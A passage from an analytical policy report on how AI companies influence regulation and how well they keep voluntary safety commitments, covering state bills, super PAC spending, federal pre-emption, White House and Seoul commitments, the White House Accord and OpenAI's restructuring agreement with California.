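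The timing and the close match suggest that Anthropic's letter had an effect. But Anthropic also gave a public-interest reason for the changes, arguing that the law should deter bad results without prescribing methods because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September 2024.

Legislators and officials have weakened other AI rules since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which mainly covered systems that make important decisions about people. Birhane and colleagues say that each draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice was weaker than the one before, but they give little detail.

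| Rule | What changed | Who wanted a weaker rule | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: from SB 1047 to SB 53 (2025) | The later law has no outside audits or shutdown duty; it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 | Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models; an expert group he convened then recommended transparency |
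| New York: RAISE Act | Maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million | Technology investors and trade groups | Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the law to match California's |
| EU: code of practice | Protections for human rights became optional | Companies took part in the drafting | A voluntary code needs companies to sign it |
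| Colorado: AI Act | A law based mainly on giving notice replaced the original in May 2026 | xAI sued, and so did the US Justice Department | Governor Jared Polis already had doubts when he signed the original |

None of these cases meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The record shows that the rules shifted towards what companies wanted and that companies worked for the shift, but each politician also had another reason to act. Drafts show that a clause disappeared but not why. Private messages between companies and the governors' offices might settle the matter.

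A large change to a draft law can also make little practical difference. Even New York's original $10 million fine would have equalled about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, too little to deter a company that expected to gain billions from a breach. California's decision not to require outside audits probably mattered more, because an audit could uncover breaches that the state would otherwise miss.

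Industry does not always get the changes it wants. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the laws. In the United States they can do so through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates.

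The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants a national framework with light regulation. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. The network has one affiliate for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on AI policy without naming its donors.

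Public First, the main rival of Leading the Future, supports stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The side favouring stricter rules was therefore well funded, although much of its money came from a frontier developer.

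The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Because the side that spent more lost, his defeat does not show that money decided the race, though it may have frightened other legislators. Bores said the spending helped draw attention to AI.

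Success rates are no better as a measure of influence. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. It lost several of its riskier bets, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it spent more than $4 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal filings and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the same analysis found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

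A super PAC can also influence legislators it never spends money against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety (WIRED, repeated in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). If so, its greatest successes would be bills that nobody introduced, which leave no record. The threat may have become less credible since the midterms. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, and two of the legislators behind major state AI laws, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

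Some much larger donations are harder to link to AI policy. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone. Musk owns an AI developer, but he also has interests in cars, rockets and social media.

### The campaign to override state laws

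Federal pre-emption means that a national law replaces state laws on the same subject. Technology companies have sought it for AI since at least 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

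President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

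The White House also opposed individual bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This looks like an open policy choice by the administration. It would be evidence of capture only if companies had prompted the intervention, which the letter does not show. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote.

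In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft was stricter on this point than California's law, which has no such requirement, but it would have stopped states from going further on others. A group of 203 state lawmakers objected that companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

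The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and one clause would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a summary that changes this clause to a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would remain in force. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, which probably explains the change better than any shift in industry's views.

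CCIA argues for pre-emption mainly on cost, estimating that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its complaint about conflicting laws is easier to check. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections.

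If Congress adopted a national standard with duties as strict as California's and paid for inspectors, companies could save money without the public losing protection, so a national standard would not be evidence of capture merely because companies asked for it. The evidence of capture would be stronger if, after sustained pressure from industry, Congress removed state duties and put little in their place.

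### Why industry involvement can help

Governments need facts that only developers have. Without them, a legislator might ban a testing method that nobody uses or set a threshold that no model reaches, and neither rule would protect anyone. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company. Independent experts could help legislators tell the two apart, which is one reason Wei and colleagues want governments to build up their own technical staff.

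A company's support for a rule does not prove capture either. Some of the experts thought certain companies cared about public safety. Others suggested that a large company might support a rule to embarrass a competitor or to make its own practices compulsory for everyone. Anthropic supported SB 53, which requires safety frameworks like those Anthropic already published, so its support is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest. A company's support for a burdensome duty it did not already meet would be better evidence of sincerity.

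### Do safety rules protect established companies?

Dickinson's prediction that smaller companies will struggle with new AI laws is most plausible where compliance has a fixed cost. If writing safety reports and running the required tests costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million spends 10 per cent. Investors might then refuse to fund the smaller company. Even without bribery, the public would lose a competitor and perhaps a safer product.

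California and New York reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large developers. A company just above the $500 million revenue line would pay 4 per cent under the same assumptions. That could still hurt the company but is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The cost of training a frontier model is a far bigger barrier. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Only three of their 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition.

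The companies' behaviour gives the theory mixed support. OpenAI's president would have had little reason to fund a campaign against safety laws if those laws protected established developers. Ball, who is sceptical of central regulation, also says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic fits the theory better because it is a large developer that supports stricter rules, but it also asked California to drop a regulator that smaller developers might have found harder to deal with.

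Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen Horowitz, whose warnings about capture seem to serve its own interests. The firm invests in start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules. Its warnings could still be right, but they deserve the same scrutiny as a large developer's request for regulation.

### Is a central regulator easier to capture?

If companies win over the leaders of a single regulator, they influence every decision it makes. Ball proposes competing private overseers instead, for practical and political reasons. *Both eyes open* (2023) makes a similar case for a market of private regulators with overlapping responsibilities, in which a developer would have to win over many of them. But its formal model does not include capture, so the paper argues this point without deriving it from the model.

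*Regulatory Markets* (2023), which also supports private regulators, says they might help the government because officials could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and could compare what the regulators told them. But it warns that private regulators might collude with one another, or help their paying clients cheat on the government's goals.

That danger seems especially serious for frontier AI, because there are so few customers. An overseer with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left, so each client would have leverage over it. A public agency with its own budget does not depend on any developer for income, though it may depend on politicians whom developers help to elect. Private oversight would be harder to capture if the government assigned overseers to developers and paid the overseers from a common levy, since developers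 could not then drop a strict one. But this would also remove much of the competition that supporters of private oversight value.

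## Scored checks: how far developers keep promises made to governments

Governments have also accepted promises from AI companies on matters that no law covered. Because these promises are public, researchers can score how well companies keep them by splitting each promise into parts and looking for evidence that the company has done each one. The main study of this kind covers promises that 16 companies made to the White House from 2023 onward. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points.

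### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks and protect their models from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

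Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores. Random guessing would have produced agreement on about half. The whole team settled the disagreements through discussion.

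| Promise | Average score | What the companies did or failed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they give the government non-public information |
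| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 per cent). The average of 53 per cent is a poor measure of frontier developers' performance, because the signatories included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

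The score for marking audio and images is too high because companies that made no models producing either, such as Anthropic, automatically received all four points. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any promise. Without this promise, the overall average would have been about 47 per cent.

The two figures for protecting model weights differ because the study scores Palantir inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the text, which gives an average of 17 per cent, but all three points in the detailed table, which raises the average to 23 per cent.

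Companies did well on promises they had commercial reasons to keep. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces encourage this. Giving the government non-public information about risks has no such benefit, and only two companies showed that they did it. The pattern has exceptions. Half the signatories scored zero on publicising rewards for people who report flaws, even though companies gain from the publicity because it leads more people to look for flaws.

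### Checking for insider threats

A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because an employee with access to the weights could steal them, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" that would match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

To score this promise, the researchers looked for a company document indicating that the company had an insider risk programme. Anthropic's safety policy mentioned one as part of its security standard, so Anthropic earned the point. The researchers found nothing specific to Nova, Amazon's flagship model at the time, and gave Amazon a zero. OpenAI also got a zero. The point is worth a third of a company's score for protecting model weights and a thirtieth of its total score.

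A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which can make a secretive company look worse than it is. Amazon, for example, may well monitor the employees who can access Nova's weights. The companies promised to have a programme but did not promise to publish details of it, and describing its methods could help a thief avoid them. Anthropic did disclose that its programme existed, though, so other companies could probably do the same without weakening their security.

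Anthropic's point could be too generous, because it rests on the company's own policy, which does not prove that the programme is robust or has ever caught anyone. A company with the same policy wording but no staff to carry it out would also have earned the point. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

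The scores also do not show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of the promises, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

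### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a more demanding set of promises, and the number later grew to 20. Each company promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and follow that framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the companies also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risks enough.

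The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four companies had one by September 2024. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them during 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai), had still not published one nine months after the Paris summit.

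It is much harder to check whether a company has followed its safety framework than whether it has one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored poorly. The researchers acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found the frameworks too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

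Most frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a specific response if a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to the comparison of frameworks in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft's framework requires further review and mitigation for any model the company rates as a high or critical risk. Microsoft presumably also decides when it has reviewed and mitigated enough.

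Companies can also change their frameworks. Google's had reached version 3.0 by the time of that comparison. Revision is often sensible, since a test that was hard in 2024 may be useless two years later, but it also lets a company that comes close to its own limit raise it. Even California's SB 53 lets large developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version with a justification.

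No one seems to have graded developers' compliance with SB 53 yet. Outsiders could check the documents that the law makes developers publish, but incident reports would be harder to check because they go to a state office. A developer that hid a serious incident could therefore still get a high score if the score were based only on public documents.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic once promised in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

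Anthropic would have broken the old pledge if it had kept training a model without adequate safeguards while the pledge was in force. Rewriting the pledge was different, because Anthropic did it openly and no contract or law required it to keep the old wording. But if a dangerous model appeared in 2027 and Anthropic carried on because a rival was close behind, the public would face the same danger as if the company had broken the old pledge.

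A scored check can miss this kind of change. Suppose a researcher checked in January 2026 whether Anthropic was keeping its pause pledge and found no sign of a breach. If the researcher repeated the check in March against the new policy, Anthropic would pass again, because the pledge was gone. A fair scorecard would keep the old promise on the list and mark it as withdrawn.

The main argument for the change is also about competition. If one developer pauses alone, a less careful rival may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. This argument is serious, but it applied just as well when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause is most valuable when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is a major one. Anthropic could waive the condition because it had set the condition for itself.

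Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and their sentence about not developing a model at all contains no exception for competitors. If Anthropic continued with a model whose risks exceeded its own limits, it might comply with its new policy and still break its Seoul promise. It could avoid the conflict by raising those limits, because the Seoul text lets each company set its own.

### Testing before release

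On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme, focused on hacking, for testing frontier models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the agencies would develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer would then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days.

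The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

Industry figures appear to have influenced when Trump signed the order. The White House had invited AI executives to watch him sign a nearly identical order in late May, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. He signed a very similar order days later, so the campaign may have achieved little beyond a short delay. The campaign would matter more if it also caused the cut from 90 days to 30, but Mondaq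 describes that cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

The agencies finished the framework by the start of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House still had not published the framework in September. The companies do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results.

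OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for testing and found the process "productive". A scorer who takes OpenAI at its word can give it a point for taking part, but cannot tell from this statement what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, but less reason to conceal which models they tested and whether the developers fixed any problems.

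### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The companies promised four layers of control, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes in most detail. The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and officials agreed on the dates below, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

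| Layer | What it should do | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company says it has a team |
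| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, and any report the company releases |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and see that problems get resolved | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee exists and has met |

The Accord sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, coordinates federal policy and met the companies to agree on the dates. Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC might therefore act against a signatory that falsely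 claimed to have hired an auditor, but one that missed the date and admitted it would probably face only bad publicity.

As of early December, no signatory seems to have named an auditor or published an audit under the Accord. Under Wang and colleagues' method, all six signatories would score zero for that layer, although none would be late.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to the company making them, and open to public checking. The December dates make the Accord more precise than the 2023 commitments. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that officials and companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The Accord's terms are also the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI.

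The Accord does worst on public checking. Outside evaluators report to a committee of the company's own board, and summaries of the Accord mention no duty to publish what they find. Each company will also hire its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, claims that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide them.

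The signatories will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. The Forum's members scored well on the 2023 commitments, and the Forum has published technical advice on implementing safety frameworks. But it is an industry body, so if it writes the audit standards, the companies will be setting the standards for their own audits.

### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

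A government can get a pledge in weeks, while a law may take years. Pledges also let companies try different methods before a legislature makes one of them compulsory. Safety frameworks are the best example. Four companies had one in September 2024, and at least 12 did by November 2025. By then, California legally required large developers to have one. New York has since adopted much the same rule. The Accord says that its measures could eventually become law.

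However, a law based on a pledge can inherit the pledge's weaknesses. If a company's framework is too vague for Stelling and colleagues to tell whether the company has followed it, a prosecutor will have the same problem.

Critics also argue that a pledge makes a law less likely, because officials can point to it as proof that they have acted. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The Trump administration has openly presented cooperation as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration launched the Accord. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell &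 Moring sees the Accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that the June order set up.

This does not prove that the Accord displaced a law. The administration had opposed strict AI rules since its first day, so it might have adopted none even if the companies had refused to sign. The 2023 commitments also fit the objection poorly, because President Biden followed them within months with the compulsory reporting order that Trump later revoked. The commitments outlasted that order, although no official was checking whether companies kept them.

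Pledges seem to have helped most where a legislature was already willing to act, as in California. At the federal level, the danger is that the Accord will become an argument for overriding state laws that, unlike the Accord, have penalties. If Congress overrode those laws and left the Accord voluntary, it would give critics their clearest example of a pledge displacing a law.

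## Case record: OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made firmer promises to California and Delaware than it had made to the White House. The two states' attorneys general obtained commitments on safety and governance in return for not opposing the new structure. California put these commitments in a signed agreement that names a court to settle disputes. A little over a year later, California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, apparently without relying on that agreement.

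### Why two states had a say

OpenAI needed the states not to object because a nonprofit controlled it. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue its directors for misusing its property, so state attorneys general do this for them. OpenAI set up its nonprofit in Delaware in 2015, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

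OpenAI's presence in California gave the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, authority over it. His office supervises charitable trusts, including nonprofits from elsewhere that do business or hold assets in the state. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that OpenAI had pledged its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Bonta could therefore have gone to court if he thought the restructuring transferred charitable property to investors for less than it was worth or put it to another use.

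California and Delaware had a lot of leverage in 2025, when OpenAI had to meet its investors' deadlines for the restructuring. That leverage came from the states' authority over a charity's property and purpose. But neither attorney general had a general power to set safety standards for AI, so they had to address safety through rules about who runs OpenAI and whose interests its directors serve.

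### From the first plan to the final one

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

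After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan, saying the goal was to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. The table summarises a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics.

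| | Structure before the change | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | It controlled the management of the business | No more than a minority shareholder's | It appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
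| Attorneys general's oversight | Over the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| AGI | The nonprofit would govern it | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

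How well the attorneys general did depends on what the outcome is compared with. It protects the mission far better than OpenAI's December proposal did, but OpenAI may have asked for more in that proposal than it expected to get. The nonprofit had more formal power under the old structure, but the board crisis of 2023 showed that it could not hold out for a week against the staff and Microsoft.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, argued that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. It pointed to Blue Cross of California, an originally nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent organisation would not have had divided loyalties, but it might have had no say over OpenAI's models.

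The nonprofit's large stake also creates a conflict of interest. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by 10 per cent, the nonprofit would lose $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has committed to charitable work. It also earns its extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worry that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

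### What the California memorandum requires

On 27 October, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a 28-clause memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Under Clause 8, the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance several interests.

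Even so, clause 8 leaves directors a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders have argued that the world will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI. A director who shares that view could approve a risky release for the sake of the mission, without citing profit.

Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and a September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority. According to Not For Private Gain, this resolution is apparently not public, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, an internal experiment with a dangerous model needs the committee's approval. Bonta is better placed to tell, because OpenAI must send him the contract that creates the approval right.

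Under clause 11, the committee can demand precautions and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The clause does not require it to use these powers, so a committee that approved every model would still comply.

Two clauses concern directors' independence. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, one more director besides the safety committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who qualifies. Boards of listed companies often decide this too, but stock exchanges give them detailed tests to apply, and the memorandum contains no such tests.

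Other clauses are meant to keep Bonta informed:

- Clause 18 makes senior company staff available to his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations".
- Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors or a move out of California.
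- Clause 20 lets Bonta hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review those transactions.

Clause 19 gives Bonta notice but no veto, so he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or prepare a court case. Clause 20 addresses the shortage of expert staff, a common cause of weak enforcement, but only for the four kinds of transaction in clause 19. In other cases, such as a model escaping from a test, the state would have to pay for its own experts.

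No clause specifies a penalty. Clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. If Bonta won a case there, a judge could order OpenAI to comply with the agreement, and the court could punish OpenAI if it disobeyed that order. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

The harshest possible consequence comes from clauses 22 and 28. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and according to the memorandum, he relied solely on what OpenAI told him. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that he was free to object. But the restructuring is complete, and undoing it would hurt investors, employees and the nonprofit, so the threat isn't very credible. In terms of the compliance inequality, OpenAI may lose little from a small breach, and the penalty for a serious deception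 may be too large for the state to carry out.

### Did California depend on OpenAI?

The memorandum opens with unusually warm statements about OpenAI's value to California. It states that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs there and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and that the company expects to hire more people and generate more tax revenue. Clause 1 keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, as long as this is compatible with the mission and the directors' legal duties. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta presented the promise to stay as a success, alongside the promises on safety and charitable assets.

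None of this was necessary to protect a charity's assets, so the state evidently wanted something more from the deal. A billion dollars is little in California's roughly $4 trillion economy, but the state's budget is more exposed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, an August 2026 report found that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

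The headquarters clause could also help with enforcement. Bonta has authority over a Delaware nonprofit only if it does business or holds assets in California, so he has a legal reason to keep it there. Some of the opening statements, such as the one that OpenAI "is excited" to deepen its commitment to its home state, read like company publicity that the state saw no reason to remove.

These passages show that California had something to lose, but not that it gave anything up. The final text alone cannot show whether it did, though earlier drafts could help. If Bonta had asked for a fully separate nonprofit board and dropped the demand in exchange for the headquarters, the state's dependence would have weakened the conditions.

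### The first year

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline in clause 14. The appointment came shortly after an uproar over the company's safety practices. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published about a year after the agreement, accepts that the appointment met the clause's requirement but suggests OpenAI made it for publicity.

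The wording of the clause leaves some doubt even about this. It requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit). Taken literally, this meant that someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, but OpenAI added a new person instead. Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve solely on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI now has two. Bonta does not seem to have objected. If he noticed the difference, letting it pass was a minor waiver and probably a sensible one, since Christiano may well be more independent than a colleague who had just left the company's board.

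The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves when they supervise the company. They include two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. The memorandum allows this overlap and requires the nine to take annual training on their separate duties. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters when the deal was announced that the safety committee needed more independence to work well.

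Some directors also have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes several, citing evidence from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman:

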